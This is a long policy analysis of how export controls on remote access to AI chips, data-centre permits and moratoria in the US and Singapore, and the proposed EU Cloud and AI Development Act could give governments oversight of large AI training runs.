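Under a ban, the data-centre operator asks who owns the customer and rejects the developer's application. The operator may keep the application but has no duty to pass it on. The developer can then train a smaller model, look for chips in China, or apply again through a front company in Singapore. If the front company is accepted, the operator will see 30,000 chips in use under the wrong customer's name. If the developer trains in China instead, the American government will have to rely on intelligence agencies or on what the company chooses to publish for information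 about the training.

If a licence is required, the data centre has to apply to BIS before it serves the customer. BIS learns who the developer is, how much compute it wants and where, and can refuse or attach conditions. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) says that BIS will review applications under the November rule case by case. One condition in BIS's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, is that the buyer has to check its own customers so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely. BIS could similarly make a licence for the Malaysian cluster depend on monthly totals of operations, or on tests of the finished model.

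A licence requirement gives an authority this information only if customers think they might get a licence. If BIS refuses nearly every Chinese applicant, data centres will stop applying, and the requirement will work like a ban.

If cloud access is open but data centres must report training runs, the data centre verifies the developer's identity, rents it the chips and sends the authority a report, as American providers would have done under the January 2024 proposal. The authority learns who the customer is, the type of chip, the expected dates and the approximate size of the run. It can compare the report with the developer's public statements and ask for more information. But it can't stop the run, and a developer from a rival country ends up with a frontier model trained on American chips.

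Whether a ban or a reporting requirement is better depends on what the authority is trying to prevent. Suppose ten restricted developers each want to train a model above 10^26 FLOP, and a ban would stop seven of them (an invented figure) from finding chips. A reporting requirement would lead to ten runs, all known to the authority, while a ban would lead to three, perhaps all unknown to it. A government worried mainly about Chinese military power will prefer the ban, though it would probably prefer reporting if the ban stopped only one or two developers. The choice is less obvious for a government worried that any developer might lose control of a model, because it may need to know about a run in time to warn others or negotiate a halt.

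Under the November rule, Chinese customers above the limit need a licence, but two exempt categories require only a report to BIS. These are shipments to American-owned companies in five countries with a high risk of diversion, and data centres that serve Chinese companies only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop. As a result, BIS gets routine reports about the uses that worry it least, and it learns of a large Chinese training run only if someone applies for a licence or discloses a violation.

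### What restricted customers have done so far

Most of the evidence of actual effects comes from the older ban on buying chips. As the United States tightened its controls, demand for chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies. Data centres there used many of the chips to serve Chinese customers, and smugglers probably took others into China.

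The American government had barred iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, from buying advanced chips, but it rented Nvidia A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Companies in this position kept training by moving to the next most convenient source of chips, which happened to be commercial clouds that keep records. Once that route closes too, the next source is likely to be less visible.

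Nvidia has also started to restrict customers. ABP Live, citing a CNBC report, says the company would not sell chips to operators that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports the same limit and calls its effectiveness unclear. The limit resembles BIS's reading of its 2023 rule, so Nvidia may just be protecting itself. The limit does little to prevent large training runs, because an operator with 100,000 chips could still rent 49,000 to a single Chinese developer, more than the Shanghai company in the example wants.

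In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). He said this before BIS released its rule, so the rule can't have caused the decision, though American pressure over smuggling may have. The Malaysian government could tell from these figures how large each site is, but not who is using it.

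It is too early to measure the November rule's effect. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Many applications would give BIS its first systematic view of these customers. If there are few, Chinese companies may have stopped renting or may be renting under other names.

### Who pays

The rule's limit, about 750 H100s, is high enough not to affect most small users. At 40% utilisation, 750 of these chips complete nearly 8 × 10^23 operations in a month, far more than were used to train AlphaFold 2. A Chinese university group would rarely need more computing power than that.

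A Chinese company that uses few chips could still lose access, depending on how BIS applies the limit. National Law Review describes the limit as applying to compute provided to "a company" with Chinese headquarters, while WilmerHale's summary suggests that BIS adds up the access of all such companies at a data centre. If BIS adds up their access, 50 small Chinese customers with 20 chips each would put a data centre over the limit, and the easiest way for it to comply would be to drop some of those customers.

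Identity checks also cost proportionally more for small customers. If tracing a customer's owners costs a provider $2,000, that is negligible beside the Shanghai developer's bill of roughly $144 million, at $2 per chip-hour, but it is a fifth of a small laboratory's $10,000 budget. Some providers would probably refuse small foreign accounts rather than check them. A reporting duty that began at several thousand chips would avoid most of this cost, but the House text sets no minimum size.

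Anthropic's shutdown of two models for all customers in June 2026 is the clearest case of ordinary users losing access because of a restriction aimed at others. A provider with good identity records could have come much closer to cutting off only the customers such an order targeted.

Countries with little compute of their own face a different problem. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need an American licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, with an exception for approved entities. A Brazilian provider therefore has to wait for a licence that an American competitor in São Paulo doesn't need, and Brazilian researchers may end up renting from the American company. This improves American oversight,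 because BIS gets monthly reports on the competitor's chips, but it makes Brazil more dependent on a foreign company for both compute and information.

Most African countries had no AI chips to rent locally in the 2023 census, so their developers have to use clouds abroad. The November rule restricts these developers only if their companies have Chinese or other restricted parents. The House text would let a future Secretary of Commerce restrict the others too. If access to American clouds became slow or uncertain, Alibaba and Huawei would be the obvious alternatives, since some African countries already have Chinese data-centre operators and no American ones. The Chinese government could then obtain records of those customers' training.

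## Can data-centre permits be used to oversee AI?

A developer that loses its account with one cloud provider can look for another, but its chips must be housed in a building that a public authority has approved. That authority could use permit applications to learn about planned clusters, attach safety or security conditions to its approval, or refuse to let anyone build. American governments have tried or considered all three since January 2025, though rarely for AI safety.

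### From zoning to operation

A large American data centre usually needs five kinds of approval, which overlap in time and come from different bodies. The first is zoning, in which a city council or county board decides whether the land may hold a data centre. The applicant describes the plot, buildings, traffic and noise. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026) cites Chris Jordan of the National League of Cities, who says that cities have been updating their zoning rules to deal with the size of the new sites. These rules cover what neighbours will see and hear. A board may not know who will use the building, because companies often apply through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name and ask officials to keep the deal confidential. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that some Texas legislators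 want every agreement between a data centre and a municipality to be public.

Federal and state agencies share the environmental approvals. The National Environmental Policy Act requires a study of a project's effects only where a federal agency has a decision to make, such as whether to lease land. State agencies issue most of the permits. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), for example, handles air pollution and stormwater runoff from construction sites, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. An application for an air permit lists the gas turbines and diesel generators and their capacity. Operators usually buy enough backup generators for the whole site, so an official can use the list to estimate a rough upper limit on the site's power use and therefore on the number of chips it can run. The official cannot tell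 from the emissions whether those chips train a model or stream films. Federal rules are unlikely to add much soon, since Lee Zeldin, head of the Environmental Protection Agency, said in June 2026 that he would not set national requirements for data centres, according to Common Dreams.

An authority can learn more from the grid connection. A utility or grid operator decides whether it can supply the site, usually under the supervision of a state commission. In Texas, Senate Bill 6 of June 2025 imposes disclosure duties on loads of 75 MW or more, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*, points out that applicants must pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, accept disconnection in an emergency and prove that they control the site. They must also disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state. An official can work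 out from the expected load how many chips the site could power. But a run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days needs only about 40 MW, so a cluster big enough for it could stay well below the Texas threshold.

For the building permit, a city or county department checks drawings of the structure, wiring, cooling and fire protection. These drawings come closest to showing the chips. One bill in Congress defines an AI data centre partly by racks that can take at least 20 kilowatts and cooling liquid that reaches individual components, both of which would appear in the drawings. An inspector who sees thousands of such racks can be fairly sure somebody will use the building for AI. But the drawings don't show whether the work will be training or inference, and the owner may file them before choosing a chip.

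Once a data centre is built, inspectors certify that it is safe to occupy. No American authority issues a general licence to run the computers, and after that certification the owner needs permission mainly for things like generators and water. A site with many turbines can count as a major source of air pollution, in which case it needs a federal operating permit that the owner must renew at least every five years.

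### Asking applicants for more

An American applicant does not normally have to say at any of these stages who will train which model. An authority could ask, though, and companies have a strong reason to answer a body whose consent they need. Texas demonstrated this in 2026. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre waiting for a connection (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). Each project had to report its subsidies, power and water use, cooling technology, effects on neighbours, and owners and controlling interests. La Nación reports that ERCOT had replies from 93% of 465 projects by 5 November.

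The governor's list included nothing about chips, customers or AI models. Adding a few questions about them would have taken little effort. Malaysia plans to ask about GPU imports, and the answers would give its government a chip count, which American permit files don't contain.

The drawback of asking early is that many applicants never build. ERCOT's queue held requests for 474 GW, more than five times the highest demand its grid has ever met. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". In September ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects totalling 66.4 GW in the top tier of its first group study and excluded 373 projects totalling 302.2 GW, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. If an AI authority compiled a register of future clusters from these applications, most of the clusters on it would never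 be built. It would do better to ask again just before the power is switched on, when the owner has bought the chips and probably signed the first tenant. ERCOT already approves that step separately for large data centres.

Power records also help check what developers report when they own their data centres and so have no separate cloud provider to confirm it. The utility that supplies the site can at least confirm when the site's load rose or fell. This independent record disappears if the company generates its own power, which American politicians increasingly want data centres to do. The GRID Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in February 2026, would require data centres to have their own power source so that households don't pay for the centres' electricity. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that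 the bill would also make data centres publish their current and future utility use. These disclosures would replace part of the lost utility record.

### Conditions on federal land

The American government came closest to writing AI oversight into a site approval in the last week of the Biden administration. Executive Order 14141 of 14 January 2025, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the Secretaries of Defense and Energy each to find, if possible, at least three federal sites that private companies could lease for frontier AI data centres. The order defined these as data centres able to develop, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches the state of the art.

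Companies would compete for the sites. The secretaries were to require applicants to describe their planned frontier training, security measures and sources of finance, to the extent they agreed that this served national security or the public interest. The winners could then apply for leases, whose terms would still bind them after construction. Owners and operators would have to follow government standards for securing buildings, equipment and model weights. They would report who had invested in the site and in the models running on it, and could be required to limit the involvement of people the secretaries considered a security risk.

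Owners and operators would also have to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, then the Commerce Department's body for testing models, to support research and evaluations. The agreement would cover models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site", so a company could not avoid it by training a model elsewhere and bringing it in. Changing chips or customers would not end the duty either.

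These terms had weaknesses. The order set no standard for models to meet and gave the institute no power to stop a training run. If one company owned the site and another trained the model, the agreement would have bound the site's owner or operator but not necessarily the developer. In an arrangement like the one at Abilene, OpenAI might have had duties only if its contract with Oracle or Crusoe passed them on. Developers who disliked the terms could also build on private land.

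President Trump expressly revoked the order six months later, in section 4 of Executive Order 14318 of 23 July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The table compares the two orders.

| | EO 14141, January 2025 | EO 14318, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Frontier AI data centres on leased federal land | Data centres needing more than 100 MW for AI, on federal or private land, and the infrastructure they depend on |
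| Planned use | Applicants describe proposed frontier training | No description of training required |
| Security | Standards that include the protection of model weights | Security considerations on military land, without AI-specific standards |
| Model evaluations | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | None |
| Investors | Reporting duty and possible limits | None |
| Energy and environment | New clean power to match the site's use hour by hour | Lighter environmental review and faster permits |

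The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) justified the revocation by citing the earlier order's "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The revocation also removed the security and evaluation terms, although an administration that objected only to the climate rules could have kept those terms. Under the January timetable, the secretaries were to announce winners by 30 June, less than four weeks before the revocation, so the evaluation terms probably never bound anyone. There is no experience of how developers behave under such a lease.

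The July order could still support modest oversight. It offers large projects faster reviews, possible loans and tax incentives, and a place on a public dashboard that tracks their permits. To count as a data-centre project, a facility must need more than 100 MW dedicated to AI "inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". A company that wants the benefits therefore has a reason to say it is building for AI. If the government asked in return for the number of chips and the name of the main user, few companies would give up months of saved time to avoid answering. The EU's proposed acceleration zones may offer a similar bargain.

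### Singapore's competition for capacity

A government can ask a lot of data-centre operators when it has little capacity to allocate, as in Singapore. Data centres used about 7% of the country's electricity in 2020, and the government had in effect stopped approving new ones in 2019. It ended the pause in 2022 with a competition run by the Economic Development Board and the Infocomm Media Development Authority. In July 2023 the two agencies provisionally awarded a total of about 80 MW to Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance.

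The agencies judged energy efficiency and what each project would contribute to Singapore's economy. They required a site's total power use to be no more than 1.3 times that of its computers. Such a competition gives officials a good reason to ask what a data centre is for, since they can't otherwise compare the economic value of two proposals. The agencies could as easily have asked about model security or training plans, but they were choosing data centres to fit a small island's power supply and set no conditions about AI models.

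The amounts were also small for frontier training. An equal share would be 20 MW, enough for about 14,000 chips like those in the earlier examples, which would need around 200 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Texas has far more land and power to offer, but if an American state imposed heavy AI conditions, applicants would soon point to easier terms in neighbouring states.

### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

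Senator Bernie Sanders proposes refusing permits rather than attaching conditions to them. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) gives the full text of his bill, S. 4214, dated 25 March 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill with him but introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, only on 23 June, with nine Democratic co-sponsors.

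The Senate bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres from the day it became law. Work already under way could not "proceed" either. A site counts as an AI data centre if somebody uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill leaves undefined. It also counts if its capacity exceeds 20 MW and it has either high-power racks or liquid cooling of the kind described above. This second test has the advantage that an inspector can apply it without knowing anything about the software.

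The pause would end only when Congress had passed one or more laws that meet many conditions and expressly lift it. The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release to ensure, among other things, that they don't threaten "the future of humanity". The laws would have to prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres would have to avoid raising electricity bills or harming the environment, create union jobs, do without subsidies and get the consent of affected communities.

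Only the approval requirement is about the safety of models, and it applies at release. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without approval, unless Congress wrote the eventual law more broadly. Congress can also amend its own laws, so a later majority could drop the conditions and end the moratorium without any AI safeguards. The bill would mainly make legislative delay expensive for the industry, giving it a reason to support some kind of AI law.

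Under the bill, the Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, covering its finances, water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and jobs. These reports would not cover chips, customers, models or training runs. However, the department could issue subpoenas and conduct inspections to check compliance with the moratorium. To decide whether a site below 20 MW was covered, an inspector would have to ask whether anyone used it for AI at scale, and could learn something about training that way. The bill sets no fine for breaking the moratorium, but it lets the department make future permits depend on compliance.

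Its chip controls could have larger effects than the building moratorium. The Commerce Department would have to prohibit exports to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. The ban would cover chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for training and running models at scale. Hardly any country would qualify if "comparable" means similar on every point. Even the EU's AI Act doesn't require a government to approve each general-purpose model before its release, and it has no rules on union jobs on building sites.

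The export ban has no end date of its own. Exports to a country without comparable laws would remain illegal even after the United States had passed its own laws and resumed building data centres. Conversely, if Canada adopted such laws before Congress did, American companies could ship chips to Canada but not install them in new data centres at home.

### Support and opposition

The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that most members of both parties rejected the idea of a moratorium when Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez presented the bill. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China, and the Democratic senator John Fetterman agreed. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, predicted less internet capacity, higher costs, and the loss of hundreds of thousands of jobs and billions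 in local tax revenue.

Whether Burgum's warning is right depends on how long the pause lasts. The United States starts with a large lead in AI compute, and existing American clusters would keep running. China would get no American chips under the bill, and Huawei could not soon replace them. The United States would therefore probably keep its lead through a pause of a few months. But the bill would continue the pause until Congress agreed on jobs, wealth, energy and AI safety together, which could take many years. China could build a lot in that time, even with inferior chips.

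The politics had changed by November 2026, when Democrats won the House by a wide margin and also took the Senate in elections where data centres were a major issue. On 17 November, a group of current and incoming House Democrats gathered outside the Capitol to call for the bill's passage (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). They included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, and Chellie Pingree, who is in line to chair the subcommittee that funds the Interior Department. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, had threatened in July to seek a nationwide moratorium if his party won the House (Siegel, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, 2026).

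Hawley became the first Republican senator to support a moratorium, and put it on a list of things for Senate Republicans to do in their last six weeks in the majority. His spokesperson said it should last until Congress passes "a bill of rights giving taxpayers guarantees of no rate increases", according to a Washington Examiner report copied on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. This condition concerns electricity bills, so Congress could meet it without passing any law on AI.

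The sponsors of S. 4214 have a different aim. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office describes the bill as a "reasonable pause" in AI development for the safety of humanity, and the bill's findings quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. But Pingree spoke on 17 November about costs, the grid and pollution, at an event hosted by Food & Water Watch, an environmental group. A majority for a moratorium would probably have to include many legislators who care mainly about utility bills and water. They might vote to lift it once they had a deal on rates, even if Congress had not yet passed an AI law.

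Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027. President Trump, whose administration has promoted data-centre construction, could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A national moratorium before the end of his term therefore looks unlikely.

### The Texas pauses

In August, Governor Abbott stopped data-centre projects in Texas's queue from going ahead until ERCOT had finished its audit. He cited the reliability of the grid and residents' safety and quality of life, not dangerous AI models. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the directive applied whether a project was for AI, cryptocurrency or ordinary cloud storage. On the day of the directive, ERCOT also halted its first group study of large loads and stopped giving approval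 to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more.

On 18 September, the trade outlet Data Center Dynamics (DCD) reported that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, had voted to pause new data-centre applications. A second pause followed on 21 September, when Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing permits for data centres, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. TCEQ had trouble carrying out the order, and two campaign groups found that some construction permits for data centres were still being issued. TCEQ said it had suspended those permits, and it shut down its automated filing system so that staff could review applications on paper.

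TCEQ resumed normal reviews by 16 November, after the governor's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information. The first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to Kern. FOX 7 Austin describes the audit as complete, but ERCOT's reports are not due until 10 December. As of 28 November, National Law Review had found no public sign that the grid pause had ended. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Abbott in the November election and takes office on 19 January 2027, has promised to then pause data centres until legislators write stricter rules.

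Existing sites carried on throughout the state's grid pause. Oracle told investors on 10 September that six of the eight buildings at Abilene were ready. Epoch AI estimates their capacity at 618 MW, which would be enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a week. It also estimates that the last two buildings came online around 1 November, though Oracle had not confirmed this. If that date is right, one of the world's largest AI sites grew during the pause.

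### Who would judge an AI condition?

A county planning board has no staff who could judge whether a model is safe to train, but it could rely on another body's judgement. Building departments often rely on a fire engineer's certificate, and EO 14141 similarly divided the work between the departments that owned the land and an institute that tested models. A local authority could require a certificate from a national AI agency before approving a large site, as long as the agency existed and had enough staff.

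Legal power is a harder problem. Planning law lets a local authority consider land use and nearby effects. If a county refused a permit because the tenant's next model might help hackers, the developer would have a good case in court that the county had exceeded its powers. A legislature can change the law, but American states may soon have less freedom to do so. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. A federal statute would avoid this conflict and spare developers different AI conditions in every county.

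### Permits that expire

The best argument against relying on construction permits for oversight is probably that a data centre's use can change after the permit is granted. The building may stand for decades, but its owner may replace the chips after a few years and the cloud provider may change customers within a week. A site could open as an inference centre and later host a frontier training run without new approval from the planning board.

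An operating licence that must be renewed would address part of the problem. Suppose every site above 40 MW needed a three-year licence from a national AI agency. The owner would report its chips every quarter, name any customer using more than 10,000 of them for longer than a month, and notify the agency before any training run likely to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Air-pollution permits already work roughly this way, requiring regular reports and a new application when the permit expires.

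Renewal alone would be too slow, because a 100-day training run could start and finish between two applications. Oversight would therefore depend mostly on the duties that apply during the licence. The proposed grid contract in Texas has similar terms. It would allow ERCOT and the utility commission's staff to audit a customer's disclosures, and allow ERCOT to reallocate the customer's transmission capacity in certain circumstances. Those powers serve the grid, but they show that a large electricity user can accept inspection and conditional supply as terms of its connection.

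Refusing to renew a permit would be a crude penalty, because the site may also serve hospitals and banks that did nothing wrong. Investors would also worry that a regulator could close a building costing billions while they were still repaying the loans. Lenders in Texas already had to plan for open-ended approval delays in 2026. An agency could reduce both problems by using fines and limits on large training jobs, and closing sites only when owners refused inspection or concealed a training run.

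### Existing sites and building abroad

Refusing new permits leaves existing compute in place, and frontier developers don't yet use most of it. During a moratorium, developers with enough money could rent more of it or move their own chips from serving customers to training. The moratorium would slow the growth of the largest training runs, since companies could no longer build much bigger clusters, but it would not prevent runs of today's size.

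The effect of S. 4214 would depend on what its restriction on "upgrading" covers. If replacing old chips with new ones counts as upgrading, capacity at American sites would stay roughly the same. If it doesn't, owners could fit faster chips in the same racks and get more computing from the same power. The bill's definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks, which supports the stricter reading, but a court would probably have to decide. Operating licences avoid this uncertainty because a legislature can apply them to existing sites after a transition period.

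Developers may also build elsewhere, perhaps without leaving Texas, since around 50 of its counties lie outside ERCOT's region. Sites that generate all their own power without a grid connection may also escape the August directive. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a note for large electricity users, advised those in a hurry to consider options that avoid ERCOT's process. Kern gives the example of a Chevron power plant that will supply Microsoft without using the grid.

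Singapore's pause on new data centres is the nearest precedent for displacement across a border. During and after the pause, data-centre companies expanded quickly in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, where land and power were cheaper. The pause probably contributed, but it can't explain all of Johor's growth, because companies wanted more capacity in the region anyway. Most of them also wanted to stay close to customers in Singapore, whereas training could in principle move further, to any country with enough power and chips.

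The American bill tries to control the chips through an export ban, which would keep most new American hardware from reaching the displaced projects abroad. The Singaporean government had no way of doing this. But the bill wouldn't stop an American developer from renting chips already installed in other countries and training there. If an American cloud provider ran the foreign site, the American government could still order the provider to produce records, but American inspectors could no longer visit.

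Fetterman and Burgum assume that a moratorium would shift AI development to China, but this prediction is untested because no country has yet paused data centres on AI safety grounds. Light permit conditions would probably drive away very little development. Reporting chip numbers and major users takes some staff time and requires an owner to give up some secrecy, while moving a large site abroad takes years of work on land, power and permits. A developer would accept many reporting requirements before moving, but an open-ended ban would leave it little choice.

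## How would the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act combine permits with localisation?

American governments have dealt with data-centre permits separately from rules about where data must stay, but the EU may soon cover both in one law. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, proposed on 3 June 2026 as COM(2026) 502, would speed up permits for data centres in Europe and require public bodies to buy cloud services that normally keep their data there.

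The Act is still a proposal and binds no one yet. According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, a page in its legislative database, Parliament has an equal say with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, so either can amend or block the text. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), a legal blog article, predicted that the rules for cloud providers would be one of the main points of dispute between Parliament and the Council. The Commission has planned for a start-up period from 2028 to 2030.

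The Commission wants the Act to reduce dependence on foreign providers. It says that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, and that European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. It also wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

The proposed Act's rules on permits and localisation have few legal links. An American company could use the faster permits, and a data centre built under them would not have to offer any of the services that public bodies must buy. The connection is mostly economic, since faster permits would increase the supply of European compute and the purchasing rules would increase demand for it.

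### Faster permits

Each member state where companies are adding data-centre capacity would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone" within six months of the Act's entry into force. The Act as a whole would apply only a year after entry into force, so legislators may need to reconcile the two dates. When choosing a zone, the government would consider grid and network capacity, clean energy, possible uses for waste heat and whether the land had been built on before.

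The government would then carry out the planning and environmental assessments for the whole zone and issue one "aggregated baseline permit". An operator would need further permits only for matters specific to its own installation. The authorities would have 12 months to decide from the day they received a comprehensive application. The baseline permit would not cover the grid connection, which may be the slowest step. The European Commission has a separate 2030 target of less than 18 months for all permits to build and run a data centre, including access to land, energy and networks.

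A baseline permit would leave authorities fewer occasions to ask about AI, because the government would issue it before knowing who would build in the zone or rent the chips. But the promise of a quick decision would give operators a reason to answer questions. Each operator would have the right to help from a "single information point", an office that assists with every authorisation over the project's life. A member state could have this office ask about chip numbers and main users, though the proposal would not require it. The state would also have to allocate resources in the zone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Asking every applicant the same questions would probably meet that standard, but refusing a site because the tenant's next model looked dangerous would be harder to justify.

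Every data centre in a zone would count as a strategic project under a separate proposed regulation that speeds up environmental assessments. The Commission could also designate individual data centres, inside or outside the zones, as "data centre strategic projects", which could receive national support and EU funding. To qualify, a project would have to meet at least two of five criteria:

- it supports essential public functions, such as research or healthcare;
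- it has highly sustainable or innovative features;
- it helps to keep the electricity grid stable;
- it uses chips, servers or quantum computers designed or made in the EU;
- it relieves a major shortage of compute and contributes to the local economy.

None of these criteria concerns the safety of the models that customers train. However, the designation would last for the project's predicted lifetime, and the Commission could withdraw it if the project stopped meeting the criteria. If legislators added a duty to report large training runs, that duty would still apply after the chips or customers changed, which a construction permit cannot ensure. An operator that broke the duty would lose its status and the attached benefits but could keep running the data centre.

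### What operators would have to report

Under Article 15, the Commission would monitor the compute available in the EU, customers' demand for data-centre capacity and the gap between the two. The article doesn't require operators to report anything. The table lists the information that companies or authorities would supply under the main provisions.

| Provision | Who supplies or collects information | What it covers | Does it concern AI training? |
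|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic projects (Article 14) | Applicants, to the Commission | Evidence that the project meets the criteria | Only if the applicant relies on it |
| Capacity monitoring (Article 15) | The Commission, with national authorities | Total compute, demand and shortages | Only as part of total AI capacity |
| Recognition and audits (Articles 17 to 21) | Cloud providers, to auditors and national authorities | Ownership, location, staff, data flows and software | Whether public customers' data trains foreign AI |
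| Changes after recognition (Article 23) | Recognised cloud providers | Anything that may affect their recognition | Only if it affects recognition |
| Risk-assessment method (Article 29) | Cloud providers, if the Commission asks | Information needed to design the method | Not specifically |

In the zones, member states would also have to base any sustainability requirements on indicators from existing EU energy-efficiency rules, which cover things such as energy and water use, not the models that customers train.

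One of the Commission's measures of success is the EU's total "AI-optimised compute", expressed partly in FLOPs. This presumably means operations per second, since it describes capacity rather than a finished training run. Suppose a member state has 100,000 chips like those in the earlier examples. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 29,000 of them. If national figures showed that 70% of the chips were in use, an official couldn't tell whether that included a frontier run or only thousands of small jobs.

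The Commission would learn more about training on publicly owned machines. It could recognise "frontier AI priority projects", in which at least three member states pool computing time to develop models near or beyond the state of the art. The EU would at least match the states' contribution from its share of European supercomputers, as far as capacity allowed, so officials would have to know how much compute each project was getting. The recognition criteria cover the project's ambition, legal form and pooled resources, but include no safety test. The proposal supports research into testing AI agents, partly to reduce unintended autonomous behaviour, but doesn't make the results a condition for receiving compute.

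### The four assurance levels

The localisation rules are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Annex II defines four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services, each harder to reach than the last. The criteria cover software but exclude hardware, so a provider could reach the top level with a data centre full of Nvidia chips, and the American government would still have influence over deliveries of new ones.

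**Level 1** is mainly about location. The provider must have an establishment in the EU and keep its infrastructure there, together with customer data, metadata and telemetry (automatic measurements of how a service is running). The public body buying the service can explicitly ask for exceptions. A European subsidiary of Microsoft or Amazon could qualify, and technicians outside the EU could provide support under safeguards. A foreign-controlled provider must also guarantee that its home country doesn't require it to report software flaws to the authorities before attackers are known to have used them. China has had roughly such a requirement since 2021, so Chinese-owned providers might fail even at level 1.

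**Level 2** adds requirements for staff and software. The provider's staff and direct subcontractors must be in the EU, and all technical support must come from there. The provider needs a cybersecurity certificate, or other proof of high standards where no certification scheme exists. It must have a plan for replacing foreign software and must block remote features that could disable the service. A foreign-controlled provider can still qualify if it shows that neither its parent company nor a foreign government can read customer data, interrupt the service or make the provider enforce foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not accept.

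**Level 3** requires staff to be EU citizens and normally rules out foreign control. The Commission could make an exception for providers from a country that met six conditions. For example, the EU would have to recognise the country's protection of personal data as adequate, and the country could have no measures to compel providers to disrupt a service. The United States would struggle to meet the condition on disruption, given its reported order to Anthropic in June 2026.

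**Level 4** allows no exception for foreign control and requires a higher grade of cybersecurity certificate. No foreign company may have effective control over how the software is designed, maintained and developed. A European-owned provider that runs its cloud on an American company's proprietary software could therefore reach level 3 with enough safeguards, but probably not level 4.

The European Commission holds that location alone does not give Europe enough control. It writes, as one of the lessons from earlier policy, that data localisation "proved to only partially solve some of the sovereignty requirements". It also argues that American providers remain subject to foreign laws and open to disruption even when they sell special European versions of their services, as they already do. American providers would presumably want to still be able to meet level 2, while their European competitors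 would gain from every public contract that required level 3 or 4.

### Which customers would need a recognised service

The levels would apply to cloud services that public bodies buy for their own use. Within a year of the Act entering into force, and at least every two years after that, member states and EU institutions would assess which public activities are important for "public order". Police work, defence, border control and public services in sectors such as energy and health are obvious candidates. For each activity they would choose level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission would set the method and could impose a different level if it considered a state's choice inadequate.

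All other public activities would need at least level 1. A town library could keep its catalogue with an American-owned provider at level 1, while the police might have to move their records to a European-owned one within 12 months. Public bodies could depart from the rules in exceptional cases, for example if no suitable recognised service existed or the cost was disproportionate.

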